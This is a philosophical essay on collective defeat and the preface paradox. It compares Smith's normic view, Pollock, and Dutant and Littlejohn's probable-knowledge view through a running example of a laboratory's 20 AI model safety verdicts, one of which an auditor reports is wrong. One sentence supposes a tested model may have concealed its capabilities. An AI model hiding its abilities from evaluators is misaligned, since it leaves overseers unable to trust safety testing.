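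In her 1991 paper, Ryan considered an author who receives a possibly mistaken report that her book contains a falsehood. Ryan concluded that if the author is justified in believing every claim in the book, she is not justified in believing the report and should dismiss it. That would be a worrying policy for a laboratory, since the more confident it was in its evaluations, the more readily it could ignore its auditors. Smith thinks Ryan may be right about some cases. On his preliminary account, the author should dismiss the report if it supports the existence of an error less strongly than her evidence supports the least supported claim in the book. Otherwise, she must accept that she has lost her justification for some of her claims. The auditor in the running example has an excellent record, so the head of evaluations cannot justify believing every verdict by doubting the auditor's report.

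### The normic view

Pollock treats high probability as a reason for belief, then looks for defeaters. Smith thinks high probability is not enough. On his normic view, evidence justifies a belief when, given that evidence, it would take a special explanation for the belief to be false. In *Between Probability and Certainty*, he describes walking into a room and seeing what looks like a red wall. If the wall is not red, there must be an explanation, such as hidden red lighting or a hallucination. But if ticket 57 wins the lottery, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to win.

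If your car fails to start and you say "that's not normal", you mean partly that something must have caused it. Smith uses "normal" in this sense, not to mean "frequent". Similarly, if model 7 passed a thorough set of tests but is dangerous, the laboratory would want to know how. Perhaps the testing software had a fault, or the model had somehow concealed what it could do. So before the auditor's report, the head of evaluations plausibly had this kind of support for each of her 20 verdicts.

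To make the view precise, Smith ranks possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, by how much explanation they would require, with the most normal worlds requiring the least. A person is justified in believing a proposition if and only if it is true in all the most normal worlds in which she has her actual evidence. If V1, V2 and the rest are each true in all of those worlds, they are all true together in any one of them, so they are consistent. Their conjunction is also true in all of those worlds, so she is justified in believing it too, as conjunction closure requires.

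The normic view implies that, before the auditor's report, the head of evaluations was justified in believing that all 20 verdicts were right, although the probability of that was only 0.36. Smith admits that the corresponding result for authors, that they can be justified in believing their books free of error, is a serious drawback, but he is less sure that it is worse than giving up conjunction closure.

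Rejecting lottery beliefs only to save closure will not persuade someone who would rather give up closure, so Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, looks for reasons that do not depend on closure. One is that if you are justified in believing something, its falsity ought to surprise you. Low probability isn't enough for surprise. If you roll a 12-sided die, a 10-sided die and a 6-sided die, the chance of getting 11, 7 and 4 in that order is 1 in 720, but that result isn't surprising, because the dice had to land somehow. Similarly, it should not surprise you to hear that a stranger's ticket has won the lottery.

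The auditor's report makes a large difference by this test. The head of evaluations should be surprised that any of her models is dangerous. But once she accepts that one is, she has no reason to be more surprised that it is model 7 than that it is any other.

Smith also argues that a justified belief must be a candidate for knowledge, meaning that it could be knowledge if conditions outside the person's evidence were right. When a colleague tells you that the staff meeting is at two, you can know this if the colleague is right and nothing odd has happened. No such conditions would let you know from the odds alone that your lottery ticket has lost. But this does not obviously count against V7, because the head of evaluations has test results for model 7 and not just odds. It would count against V7 only if the auditor's report prevented her from knowing that the model was below the threshold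 even when it really was.

### Differential Defeat

Ryan's principle does not account for differences in support. To show why it should, Smith imagines that you make three claims to a leading primatologist. You say that bonobos can pass the mirror self-recognition test, which you read in an encyclopaedia; that Madagascar once had lemurs larger than humans, which you read in a newspaper; and that the barbary macaque is the only old world monkey without a tail, which you heard in conversation. She tells you that something you just said is wrong, but leaves before she can explain. Giving up all three beliefs seems an overreaction. It would be reasonable to give up only the claim about the macaque, since it had the weakest support.

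Smith generalises this into the Principle of Differential Defeat. If a person is justified in believing each proposition in a set and learns that at least one is false, she loses her justification for the ones that were least justified before and keeps it for the rest.

The principle follows from the normic view, which arranges the worlds compatible with your evidence in concentric spheres, with the most normal ones at the centre. A claim's degree of support is the number of spheres throughout which it is true. If the claims about the macaque, the lemurs and the bonobos have degrees 1, 2 and 3, all three are true throughout the innermost sphere, so the primatologist's remark rules that sphere out. The most normal worlds left are in the next sphere, where the claim about the macaque is sometimes false but the other two are still true. Her remark therefore lowers each claim's degree by one,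 so you lose the claim about the macaque, which falls to zero, and keep the others, which now have degrees 1 and 2.

Small differences in support can matter a great deal, which is awkward. Suppose 19 of the verdicts have equal support, but the laboratory ran one more useful test on model 20. If that test gives the verdict on model 20 a higher degree of justification, an at-least-one report leaves the head of evaluations justified in believing that verdict and none of the others. Smith replies that degrees of justification, unlike probabilities, come in whole steps, and that each step might be large, so one more test might not raise the degree. He concedes that this may not remove the worry entirely, and without an account of how large a step is, a laboratory could not tell whether its extra test was enough to keep belief in the verdict justified.

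### From at least one error to exactly one

If the auditor reports only that at least one of the 20 verdicts is wrong, Differential Defeat applies directly. Since the verdicts have equal support, all are among the least justified, and she loses her justification for every one. This result doesn't require independence.

An exactly-one report needs another step, because it also tells her that the remaining 19 verdicts are right. Smith adds single-premise closure, the principle that a person who is justified in believing one proposition is justified in believing anything that follows from it. This is much weaker than conjunction closure, and Lockeans can accept it too. The derivation runs:

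1. If V7 is true, then V7 is not the only false verdict. Before the report, she was justified in believing V7, so she was also justified in believing that it was not the only false verdict. The same holds for each of the others.
2. She now has 20 justified propositions of the form "this verdict is not the only false one". An exactly-one report tells her that one of them is false.
3. By Differential Defeat, she loses her justification for whichever of these 20 propositions had the least.
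4. If she is no longer justified in believing that V7 is not the only false verdict, she can't be justified in believing V7, because the first follows from the second.

If she is still justified in believing that V7 is not the only false verdict, she is also justified in believing V7, because V7 follows from that proposition and the auditor's report.

The detour matters when verdicts depend on one another, as those on models 6 and 13 do. If she is told that exactly one verdict is wrong, she may keep believing these two, even if they have the weakest support, while giving up better supported verdicts, because she has strong evidence that neither is the only mistake. If she is told only that at least one verdict is wrong, she would give up both, because they might be wrong together.

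Epistemic independence rules out such links. Because the verdicts are also equally supported, she is equally justified in believing of each one that it is not the only mistake. She therefore loses her justification for all 20 of those propositions, and so for all 20 verdicts. In terms of normality, the most normal worlds in which the auditor is right include, for each of the 20 verdicts, one in which only that verdict is false, so no verdict is true in all of these worlds.

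So in the running example, Smith agrees with Pollock and Ryan that no verdict is justified any longer. He disagrees with Ryan about more ordinary cases, where some verdicts usually have better support than others.

### The looters

In *Against Legal Probabilism*, Smith also makes an argument about criminal trials that seems to support giving up all the verdicts. Smith imagines a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop. The cash register shows that only one of them paid, but nobody issued a receipt. The police arrest Joe, one of the 100. He is 99 per cent likely to be a thief, but Smith argues that convicting him would be wrong.

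Suppose the court convicts Joe, and the police then use camera footage to identify the other 99 people. The evidence against each of them is the same as against Joe, so the court would have to convict them too. But it would then have convicted 100 people of 99 thefts, knowing that one of them was innocent. Smith thinks this amounts to deliberately convicting an innocent person. Convicting only some of the 100 would be arbitrary, so the court must acquit them all.

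This case resembles the choice about the verdicts, and it challenges the accuracy argument for believing all 20. Convicting everyone would give the court 99 correct convictions and one mistake, yet it still seems wrong. Smith compares it with framing one innocent person to calm a community after a series of crimes. He acknowledges that authorities who frame someone know who the innocent person is, whereas the court that convicts all 100 knows only that one of them is innocent. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de re* and the second *de dicto*. Smith doesn't think the distinction excuses the court. If a leader orders officials to frame an innocent person chosen at random, and never to tell him who it was, his ignorance does not make the order any better.

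Littlejohn agrees that Joe's case rests on naked statistical evidence and that such evidence is not enough for conviction. But he rejects Smith's explanation, especially its extension to belief. It would plainly be wrong for the head of evaluations to believe V13 if she knew that V13 in particular was false. Littlejohn denies that believing 20 verdicts is just as bad when she knows only that one of them is false.

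Littlejohn begins with T. M. Scanlon's example of a technician trapped in a television transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup final. On Scanlon's view, we should compare the technician's complaint with each viewer's separately rather than add up the disappointments of millions of viewers, because no single person suffers the total. Littlejohn then describes a choice between two ways of stopping a deadly comet. If a missile is used, a man called Bob will certainly lose his arm. If a laser is used, it will release dust that kills one of 40 million Californians at random. If only individual complaints count, Bob's is the strongest, because each Californian faces only a 1 in 40 million chance of death. On this view, knowing that some unidentified person will die matters much less than knowing who it will be.

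Littlejohn does not endorse this as a moral view, but he accepts something like it for beliefs. According to the separateness of propositions, an idea he takes from Selim Berker, we should assess each belief on its own merits and not trade it off against others. For each verdict, the head of evaluations should compare believing it with suspending judgement. If believing is better in each case, the known error in the set is not a further objection. It matters only if it changes how likely each verdict is to have the properties a good belief should have.

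This is a good reply to the argument from the looters. Convicting an innocent person wrongs that person, and the 99 correct convictions don't make up for it, whereas a false belief that model 13 is below the threshold does not wrong model 13, and any harm it does comes from what people do with the model. The verdicts also have a better legal comparison than Joe's case. Smith recounts Dutant and Littlejohn's example of a judge who has convicted many defendants on strong evidence and then learns from a reliable source that one of them is innocent. She ought to look for the mistake, but it is much less clear that she should stop believing that any of them is guilty. If people react differently to this judge and to the court that convicts all 100 looters, the known error can't be the only thing wrong in the looters case.

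But separateness does not refute the normic view, because Smith can assess V7 on its own. He can ask whether it is true in all the most normal worlds in which the laboratory has its test results and the auditor has made the report. If the verdicts are equally supported and independent, it is not. Pollock also argues against V7 in particular, although he uses the other verdicts as premises. Littlejohn shows that a known error somewhere in a set is not in itself a reason to give up every member. He still has to show that this error does not undermine each verdict separately, and for that he needs his own account of what justifies a belief.

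### Is it too sceptical to give up all the verdicts?

The most common complaint about collective defeat is that it rules out too many beliefs. In the quiz, one wrong answer would defeat the quiz-taker's belief in the 99 correct ones. Francesco Praolini imagines a more extreme case, in which a book contains practically everything its author justifiably believes. An all-knowing referee tells her that exactly one claim in it is false. If that defeats her belief in every claim in the book, she is left with almost no justified beliefs.

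Smith can avoid most of this because equal support is rarer than the examples suggest. Such a book would contain claims like "I am not a turnip" as well as claims about which Scottish railway station is busiest, and the referee's report would cast doubt on only the weakest of them. Even in an eye test where the optometrist says the patient misread exactly one character, some characters are easier to confuse than others.

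When the support really is equal, Smith thinks giving up every belief is less implausible than it sounds. Suppose you are looking at a row of cereal boxes in a supermarket and learn that one is empty, but you can't tell which by looking. Smith finds it plausible that you are no longer justified in believing that any particular box contains cereal, at least until you pick it up.

The example is persuasive for a short row on a shelf, but less so for a warehouse with a million boxes, one of them empty. Most people would go on believing that the box they took home had cereal in it. On the normic view, the size of the set makes no difference, provided the verdicts are equally supported. One known error removes the justification for believing any of them, even in a set of a million, where each verdict is 99.9999 per cent likely to be true.

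Smith accepts a result of this kind in an example from Marvin Backes. Helen has a peanut allergy and has bought a brownie labelled "peanut free". She then reads that a bag of contaminated flour has gone into circulation. The chance that any of it is in her brownie is tiny, but Smith thinks she should stop believing that the brownie is peanut free. He points out that people take such news very seriously. In September 2018, after needles were found in a few supermarket strawberries in Australia, shops withdrew the fruit and consumers were strongly advised to return or throw away any they had bought, even though Australians ate millions of strawberries a week.

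This is weak evidence about belief, because someone can throw away a strawberry she believes is safe when strawberries are cheap and swallowing a needle is terrible. Smith does stop the defeat from spreading to everything. On his account, a belief survives if the bad news could be true in some more normal way than by that belief being false. When Helen, who owns a flat in New York, reads that a fire has destroyed a flat there, she may go on believing that hers is still there if she knows that it has sprinklers and safe wiring. But the head of evaluations has no such reassurance about any of her models, because the verdicts are equally supported.

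The figures for 20 verdicts make the result look even stranger. A report of exactly one error leaves each verdict as likely as before, yet on the normic view she goes from being justified in believing all of them to being justified in believing none. Praolini argues that a report of only one error ought to be good news to someone who expected several, and Littlejohn makes a similar argument with his case of the 100 letters. Smith replies that this assumes what he denies. If conjunction closure is true, she was justified in believing there were no errors, so in one sense she expected none and the news is bad. This reply is consistent, but it will appeal only to people who already accept that she could be justified in believing something that was probably false.

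The charge of scepticism still needs some qualification. On the normic view, she may remain 95 per cent confident in each verdict, and she is justified in believing that each model is very likely to be below the threshold and that 19 of the 20 are. She loses only her justification for outright belief about any particular model, and for Smith it need not be irrational to keep that belief for a while. But this is a great loss if she needs outright belief to be relieved about model 7 or to treat its safety as settled. The larger the set, the harder it is to accept that one error can cause this loss, and neither Pollock's principle nor Smith's takes the size of the set into account.

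### Consistency relative to a question

Some theories keep consistency without making her give up every verdict in every context. Smith mentions Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory and the theory in Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow's *Epistemology Normalized* (2023). Both make justification depend on a question, or on a partition, which is a division of the possibilities into separate answers.

In Leitgeb's theory, roughly, a rational belief must have a stably high probability, meaning that it stays more likely true than false given any new information compatible with it. Suppose the question is which of the 20 verdicts is wrong, so that there are 20 answers with a probability of 0.05 each. The belief that V7 is not the wrong one is not stable, because the head of evaluations could learn that the wrong one is either V7 or V8. This is compatible with her belief but would reduce its probability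 to 0.5. The same goes for every other verdict, so she may believe only that one of the 20 is wrong.

If the question is whether V7 is true, the only answers are yes, with probability 0.95, and no, with probability 0.05. The information that the error is in V7 or V8 does not correspond to any combination of those answers, so it no longer counts against believing V7, and she may believe it. She may also believe V8 when the question is whether V8 is true, and likewise for each of the other verdicts.

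Her beliefs are consistent within each question, and she does not have to become sceptical about each model as soon as the auditor speaks. But she has to accept that, on the same evidence, she can be justified in believing V7 when someone asks about model 7 but not when someone asks which of the 20 models is dangerous. If the laboratory wants a single list of the models below the threshold, stability is no more help than the best-guess view, because it leaves her no verdict to put on the list.

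## Can all the verdicts be believed because each is probably knowledge?

Dutant and Littlejohn hold that it is rational to believe something if and only if it is sufficiently likely, given your information, that you can know it. On this probable-knowledge view, the head of evaluations should ask how likely it is that she can know V7, and do the same for each of the other verdicts. If the likelihood is high enough for every verdict, she may believe all 20 and put them on the list, and believe the auditor as well.

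Nobody can know something false, so the probability that she can know V7 is at most the probability that V7 is true, which is 0.95 after the auditor's report. It may be lower, because a true belief can fall short of knowledge. If c is the probability that she can know a verdict given that it is true, then the probability that she can know V7 is 0.95 × c.

In a lottery, c is zero, since most philosophers agree that nobody can learn from the odds alone that a ticket has lost. So the belief that ticket 57 has lost has no chance of being knowledge, however large the lottery, and it is not rational to hold it. But a quiz-taker seems to know that Sacramento is the capital of California, even after hearing that one of her 100 answers is wrong. Dutant and Littlejohn, in *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, think that a reader who knows that a suitably long book contains exactly one error can still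 know every true claim in it. If the same is true of the verdicts, c is 1, and each of the 20 has a 95 per cent chance of being one the head of evaluations can know.

The view also distinguishes tested models from untested ones, which the Lockean view had to treat alike. If the laboratory had run no tests, her only evidence would be the auditor's odds, so c would be zero and she should not believe V7.

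### Why knowledge and not just truth?

The argument for this view has the same structure as the Lockean argument from accuracy. Dutant and Littlejohn agree with Lockeans that a rational person weighs the chance of a good belief against the chance of a bad one, but they disagree about which beliefs are good. Veritists think a belief is good if it is true, whereas Dutant and Littlejohn are gnosticists, who think it is good only if it is knowledge.

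Their rule is that believing is rational when its expected cost is no greater than that of the alternatives. Suppose that believing something without knowing it has a cost of B, that failing to believe something you could have known has a cost of M, and that k is the probability that you can know it. Then:

1. The expected cost of believing is (1 − k)B.
2. The expected cost of not believing is kM.
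3. Believing is rational when (1 − k)B ≤ kM, which is to say when k ≥ B/(B + M).

They assume that B is at least as large as M but not vastly larger, so the threshold can be anywhere from a half to somewhere short of certainty. If B is nine times M, the threshold is 0.9, and she may believe each of the 20 verdicts only if c is at least 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. Suppose one true verdict in ten falls short of knowledge, perhaps because a badly designed test gave the right answer by luck. Then k is 0.855, and she should suspend judgement on all 20. So the laboratory's tests must meet a higher standard on this view than on the Lockean view with the same threshold.

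Most people would agree that knowing something is better than being right about it by luck, but being right by luck might still be better than having no belief at all. To rule out lottery beliefs, Dutant and Littlejohn therefore need to argue that truth is not enough to make a belief good. They appeal to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that feeds a person a lifetime of artificial experiences. Someone inside it might happen to have a few true beliefs about the world outside, and Dutant and Littlejohn don't think those beliefs are good to have. A Lockean can reply that they are good, just not as good as knowledge. I don't see how either side could prove the other wrong, but anyone who thinks that lottery beliefs are irrational has a reason to side with Dutant and Littlejohn.

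Some other philosophers also start from knowledge but don't use probabilities. On their view, which Dutant and Littlejohn call Knowledge Duplication, a belief is rational if the believer is sufficiently similar "on the inside" to someone who knows. This also seems to allow belief in every quiz answer. But suppose that two equally good quiz-takers answer one question each and learn that one of them didn't know the answer. Intuitively, both should suspend judgement. If they instead answer 200 questions each and learn that each of them made a mistake or two, both can go on believing all their answers. This difference is hard to explain by how similar they are to people who know, but probability explains it easily, since the chance of knowing a given answer is a half in the first case and may be about 0.99 in the second. For the same reason, the head of evaluations should not believe either of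 two verdicts after learning that exactly one is wrong.

### Defeaters as evidence of ignorance

On the probable-knowledge view, defeaters are what Dutant and Littlejohn call "indicators of ignorance", meaning evidence that you are not in a position to know something. A partial defeater makes it less likely that you can know it, and a full defeater makes that too unlikely for belief to be rational.

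A Lockean would naturally say instead that a defeater is evidence that makes a belief less likely to be true. The two accounts usually agree. If you think it is Sunday and then see your neighbours rushing to work, you are both less likely to be right and less likely to know. But the accounts disagree about an example with two suspects, Inge and Agatha. An investigator, Agnes, thinks that the case against Inge is purely statistical and that an eyewitness saw Agatha commit a different crime. Then she realises that she has mixed up the files, and that the witness saw Inge while the case against Agatha is statistical. Because the statistics are more reliable than the witness, Inge's guilt is now less probable and Agatha's more probable. Yet it is now rational for the first time to believe that Inge is guilty, and no longer rational to believe that Agatha is. If defeaters always worked by making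 a belief less likely to be true, Agnes's discovery could not have defeated her belief about Agatha.

Similarly, suppose the laboratory's head of evaluations finds that the software that scored model 7's tests was broken, but also learns that 97 per cent of comparable models are below the threshold. V7 is still very probable, perhaps more so than before. But her only evidence for it is now the proportion, so she can't know V7 and should stop believing it.

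On this account, news of an error somewhere in a set matters only if it makes each member too unlikely to be knowledge, so there is nothing special about collective defeat. Dutant and Littlejohn give the example of a memorised phone book. Someone who was 95 per cent confident in each of its thousands of entries should become more confident in each on learning that exactly one is wrong. Littlejohn even says that belonging to a large set with a single known falsehood is often excellent evidence that a belief is knowledge.

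### The 100 letters

Littlejohn develops this into an argument that consistency is not required. Aunt Agnes writes to tell you that Vic has died, Grandma Brenda writes that Charis has died, and so on through 100 letters. All the writers are trustworthy, their reports are independent, and you are 95 per cent confident in each. With each letter you have another reason to grieve. He then compares two ways the story might continue:

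- In Mere Expectation, you memorise the letters and realise that each has a small chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 100 × 0.05, or five.
- In Conviction, you do the same, but a reliable source then tells you that one and only one of the letters is wrong.

Almost everyone accepts that you can rationally believe all 100 letters in Mere Expectation. If you couldn't, you would have to give up most of what you learn from other people, since anyone who relies on testimony often enough should expect to be misled now and then. Littlejohn turns this into two principles:

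- Expected Error Tolerance: it can be rational to believe something that belongs to a large set of similarly supported beliefs, even if the expected number of errors in the set is much larger than one.
- Limited Expected Error Tolerance: it cannot be rational to believe something that belongs to such a set if the expected number of errors is greater than the expected number of accurate beliefs.

His first argument is that you are better off in Conviction. In Mere Expectation, there is about a 96 per cent chance that two or more of the letters are wrong. In Conviction, you know that only one is wrong, and your confidence in each letter can rise from 95 to 99 per cent. If you were entitled to believe the letters before, it would be strange for good news about them to take that entitlement away. It would also be strange to stop grieving altogether on learning that one of the 100 people is alive.

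The argument is strongest for large sets, because a report of exactly one error is good news only if you expected more than one. If the head of evaluations initially thought each of her 20 verdicts was 95 per cent likely to be right, she expected exactly one error, so the report should not change her confidence. If better tests had made each verdict 99 per cent likely, she would have expected only 0.2 errors, and the same report would lower her confidence in each verdict to 95 per cent. She might still be entitled to believe them, but she would have to argue that 95 per cent was enough, because the news would not have improved her position.

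Littlejohn's comparison also doesn't directly cover a report of at least one error, which is never good news.

The second argument is about why some expected errors are tolerable and others aren't. If you accept both tolerance principles, you think that expecting five errors in 100 letters is tolerable but that expecting 60 is not. Littlejohn's explanation is that each letter has only a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in the first case, while each is probably wrong in the second. Defenders of the consistency principle can't use this explanation, because they think you must stop believing at least some of the letters in Conviction, where each has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. They need another explanation of why one known error is less tolerable than five expected ones.

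The normic view does supply one. Before the report, a letter could be wrong only if something abnormal had happened. After it, you know that something abnormal has happened, and it could as easily have happened to Aunt Agnes's letter as to any other. Smith can also reject the second tolerance principle, since he thinks it can be rational to believe something highly improbable. So the argument doesn't show that he contradicts himself, but it does show how much he has to give up to resist it, because for most people the low chance of error is what makes it reasonable to trust a letter.

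### A choice between three quizzes

Dutant and Littlejohn reach the same conclusion by asking what you would prefer. You and nine equally knowledgeable friends have each answered 200 quiz questions. Consider three outcomes:

- (a) You go on believing all your answers, knowing that exactly one is wrong.
- (b) You go on believing all your answers, having learned that nine of the ten sets contain ten mistakes each and that the other contains none.
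- (c) You learn the same thing as in (b), but suspend judgement on all your answers.

In (b), the expected number of mistakes in your set is nine, so each answer has a 191 in 200 chance of being right, compared with 199 in 200 in (a). They expect you to prefer (a) to (b). They also expect you to prefer (b) to (c), because it seems excessive to stop believing that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize when you are more than 95 per cent likely to know it. If your preferences are transitive, you also prefer (a) to (c), so you would sometimes rather have beliefs you know to be inconsistent than suspend judgement.

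For anyone who finds 95 per cent too low, they suggest a case with 20,000 questions and four expected mistakes, which gives you a 99.98 per cent chance of knowing each answer. Someone who still thinks you should suspend judgement must either demand near certainty for every belief or say that a fact about the whole set can defeat a belief that is almost certain to be knowledge. They reject the second option because they think we should assess beliefs one at a time.

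I think this is less effective against Smith than the letters are. In (b), you have learned that nine of the ten sets are faulty. If all the answers are equally supported and independent, your set is faulty in some of the most normal worlds, and any of your answers could be among the mistakes. The normic view would therefore count your answers as unjustified in (b) as well as in (a). Smith could admit that he would rather keep them but deny that this makes them justified. But in Mere Expectation, nobody has told you about any mistakes, so he can't say that a report has defeated your beliefs.

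Dutant and Littlejohn also object to using only the most normal worlds to decide what is rational. Suppose one bet pays $5 if p is true and nothing otherwise, and another pays $5 if q is true and 50 cents otherwise. You are equally confident in p and q, and both are true in all the most normal worlds. The second bet is obviously better, but a rule based only on those worlds would rank the bets equally, because both pay $5 in all of them. Dutant and Littlejohn call this weak evidence against the normic view, which seems right, because Smith's theory is about belief and he can use a different rule for bets.

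### Backes, Praolini and Goodman

Smith treats the quiz as typical of a group of recent cases, including ones by Marvin Backes, Francesco Praolini and Jeremy Goodman. In each case, a person seems entitled to keep beliefs they know to be inconsistent.

Backes's case appears in the 2019 paper *A bitter pill for closure*. Cases of this kind count against conjunction closure as well as against the consistency principle.

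The title of Praolini's 2019 paper, *No justificatory closure without truth*, points to the one easy way of keeping closure, which is to say that only true beliefs can be justified. That would remove the inconsistency, but it would also mean that good evidence can never justify a false belief. The probable-knowledge view gives up closure instead, and it is least sceptical when the set is large. Suppose a book contained practically everything its author justifiably believed, and exactly one of its million claims was false. Each claim would have up to a 99.9999 per cent chance of being something she could know, so she could go on believing them all.

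Goodman's unpublished paper "I'm mistaken" draws attention to links between answers, and Smith credits him with the point that two linked answers may both be unlikely to be the one mistake. This also matters for the probable-knowledge view. If the verdicts on models 6 and 13 must be right or wrong together, a report that exactly one verdict is wrong implies that those two are right, and each of the other 18 is about 94.4 per cent likely to be right. With a threshold of 94.5 per cent, she could believe the two linked verdicts and none of the others. The view lets her believe all 20 only if the links are weak enough, or the threshold low enough, for every verdict to pass.

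### Does she still know the true verdicts?

Everything so far depends on c being high after the auditor's report. Smith doubts that Dutant and Littlejohn can take this for granted. Under Nozick's sensitivity condition, you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Smith applies this to the quiz-taker who keeps all her answers after hearing from the quizmaster. She would still have believed each answer even if it had been the wrong one. If that is enough to prevent knowledge, she no longer knows any of her answers, c falls to zero, and the probable-knowledge view requires her to give up all of them. Someone who accepted the sensitivity condition might even end up accepting the consistency principle in every case.

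Dutant and Littlejohn can reject the condition, as Smith himself would. He argues that people can reasonably disagree about whether the quiz-taker knows her answers, and therefore about what the probable-knowledge view implies.

It is also not obvious that her beliefs fail the condition, which concerns what she would have believed if the answer had been false. If Sacramento had not been the capital of California, she would presumably have learned a different city at school. If model 7 had been dangerous, good tests would probably have shown it, and the laboratory would have reached a different verdict. Her belief in V7 is sure to fail only if we suppose that the laboratory still reached this verdict and that it was the mistaken one. A lottery belief fails on either reading, because the odds would have been the same if ticket 57 had won.

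Smith's other charge is harder to answer. Someone who thinks that the quiz-taker still knows her true answers will naturally think that she is still justified in believing them. A theory should give us some insight into whether both judgements are correct. The Lockean and normic views give definite but different answers. On the probable-knowledge view, he says, the matter comes close to being a brute fact that "gets settled by fiat". He has the same worry about the preface case. Whether the writer's past mistakes justify her in believing that her new book contains errors would depend on whether they allow her to know it, which is no easier to determine.

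Dutant and Littlejohn have the beginnings of an answer. They distinguish the risk of believing without knowing, which depends on your information, from danger, which depends on the facts of your situation. Suppose the quiz-taker could easily have been wrong about whether Ireland was neutral in the Second World War. That gives her little reason to think she could easily have been wrong about Sacramento, because the two questions are unrelated. If knowledge requires that you could not easily have been wrong, she can still know the capital of California despite a mistake on another question. This is a substantive claim about knowledge, not a stipulation, but it works best for a quiz on unrelated topics. Whether the head of evaluations could easily have been wrong about model 12 depends on what went wrong in evaluating model 13.

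The distinction between risk and danger also has an odd consequence that Dutant and Littlejohn accept: you can be in a position to know something that it is not rational for you to believe. Suppose the quizmaster had said that most of her answers were wrong. She should then give up all of them, since each is probably not knowledge. But if she went on believing that Sacramento was the capital, that belief might still be knowledge.

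They illustrate this with an example from Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can be in any of 60 positions, and you can tell where it is to within one minute. If the hand is at 2, the most you can know is that it is somewhere from 1 to 3. But as far as you can tell, it might be at 1 or at 3, and in either case you couldn't know that it was from 1 to 3. So you can know this even though, given what you can tell, there is only a 1 in 3 chance that you can. Philosophers dispute Williamson's description of the case. If he is right, the quiz-taker's knowing an answer isn't enough to show that she is rational to believe it, and anyone arguing from her knowledge must add that she probably has it. Dutant and Littlejohn rely only on clear cases of knowledge, in which the belief also looks good from the believer's own point of view.

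### If knowledge requires certainty

An anonymous paper, *Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism*, accepts for the sake of argument that the true verdicts remain knowledge and derives from this a problem for infallibilists. Infallibilists hold that you know something only if its probability on your total evidence is 1. Many of them think that we know a great deal, even though this requirement may seem to lead to scepticism. On Williamson's version, your evidence consists of everything you know, so anything you know has a probability of 1.

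The paper uses Littlejohn's letters. For the verdicts, suppose that model 13 is the dangerous one. The derivation then runs:

1. After the auditor's report, the head of evaluations knows each of the 19 true verdicts, so each has a probability of 1.
2. If several propositions each have a probability of 1, so does their conjunction. It is therefore certain on her evidence that all 19 are true.
3. She also knows from the auditor that at least one of the 20 verdicts is false, so that has a probability of 1 too.
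4. Together, these entail that V13 is false. Whatever follows from something with a probability of 1 also has a probability of 1, so V13 has a probability of 0.

This is absurd. The auditor did not mention model 13, and the evidence for V13 was as good as the evidence for the other verdicts, yet her evidence now rules V13 out completely. And if it is still rational for her to believe all 20 verdicts, she can rationally believe something with no chance of being true.

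The paper considers three replies. The first is that the absurdity comes from assuming she should update her probabilities in the standard way. Before the report, she had no more reason to suspect V13 than any other verdict, so standard updating would give each verdict the same 1 in 20 chance of being the false one. Williamson thinks evidence does not always work like this. But even if standard updating has exceptions, it is hard to see why this case would be one, and it still seems wrong that the evidence for V13 should suddenly be worthless.

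The second reply is that the result is no stranger than the common view that complicated truths of logic have a probability of 1 even when nobody has noticed they are true. But truths of logic have that probability whatever the evidence, and a person could in principle work them out by thought alone, while nobody could work out whether model 13 is dangerous without evidence.

The third reply is that people confuse the probability that V13 is true with the probability that she knows V13, and that the second can be high even if the first is zero. But she can know V13 only if it is true, so the probability that she knows it can't be higher than the probability that it is true.

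This last point makes the problem especially serious for Dutant and Littlejohn. If V13 has no chance of being true, it has no chance of being knowledge, so on their view she should not believe it. She would be entitled to believe at most the other 19 verdicts. But Littlejohn rejected this advice as far too externalist, because she cannot tell which verdict to leave out.

So a person can't combine infallibilism with the claim that she knows all the true verdicts. An infallibilist who gives up that claim can say that each verdict has a probability of 0.95 and that she therefore knows none of them. But if she can work this out, the probable-knowledge view requires her to drop them all, as Pollock and Smith do. To keep the verdicts, Dutant and Littlejohn need fallibilism, on which a person can know something that has a probability below 1.

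Their paper on defeaters leaves room for this. In it, they take no official position on how evidence is related to knowledge, and they see independent reasons to want an account on which a person can know something that is less than certain. *Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism* points out that Littlejohn has also defended a restricted view, on which your evidence includes what you know without inference but not what you infer. The laboratory inferred its verdicts from test results, so the derivation would not apply to them. This is less clear for the letters, because philosophers disagree about whether we infer what other people tell us. The problem would also return for any set of beliefs formed without inference.

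Fallibilism faces another problem, which the paper distinguishes from the one about probability. If the head of evaluations knows the 19 true verdicts and also knows that one of the 20 is false, she can deduce from what she knows that model 13 is dangerous. If careful deduction from several known premises always produced knowledge, she could identify the dangerous model without running another test. Fallibilists can explain why she can't rationally draw this conclusion. On her evidence, it has only a 5 per cent chance of being true, and so at most a 5 per cent chance of being knowledge. But fallibilists then have to give up conjunction closure for knowledge as well as for justified belief.

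## May one keep some of the verdicts, or keep them all until the error is found?

Many philosophers think that giving up all 20 verdicts is too sceptical, but anyone who counts all 20 as justified has to give up conjunction closure. The head of evaluations might avoid both problems by dropping some verdicts and keeping the rest, or by keeping all of them while she looks for the mistake.

### Dropping verdicts at random

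Suppose she draws lots and drops V4 and V17. Her tests of model 5 were no better than her tests of model 4, so if a colleague asks why she still believes V5 but not V4, she can only say that she drew V4, which is not evidence about either model. If justification depends on evidence, V4 and V5 are still equally justified after the draw.

Dropping verdicts 4 and 17 also commits her to believing that one of those two models is the dangerous one, since exactly one of the 20 verdicts is false and she still believes the other 18. Someone who drops verdicts to keep conjunction closure has to accept this conclusion, although it has only a 2 in 20 chance of being true. She could drop more, but she would have to drop 11 before the error was more likely than not to be among them, and 18, leaving only two that she believes, before the probability reached 0.9.

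Smith finds a subtler view in work by Gilbert Harman and Thomas Kroedel. On this view, you can justifiably believe of some lottery tickets that they have lost, but not of too many at once. Similarly, if 20 people are waiting for a bus with 18 seats, any of them may get on, but not all of them. This view keeps a form of conjunction closure, because you may combine any beliefs that you may hold at the same time. Smith objects that your justification for a belief would then depend on how many similar beliefs you had already formed, as well as on your evidence.

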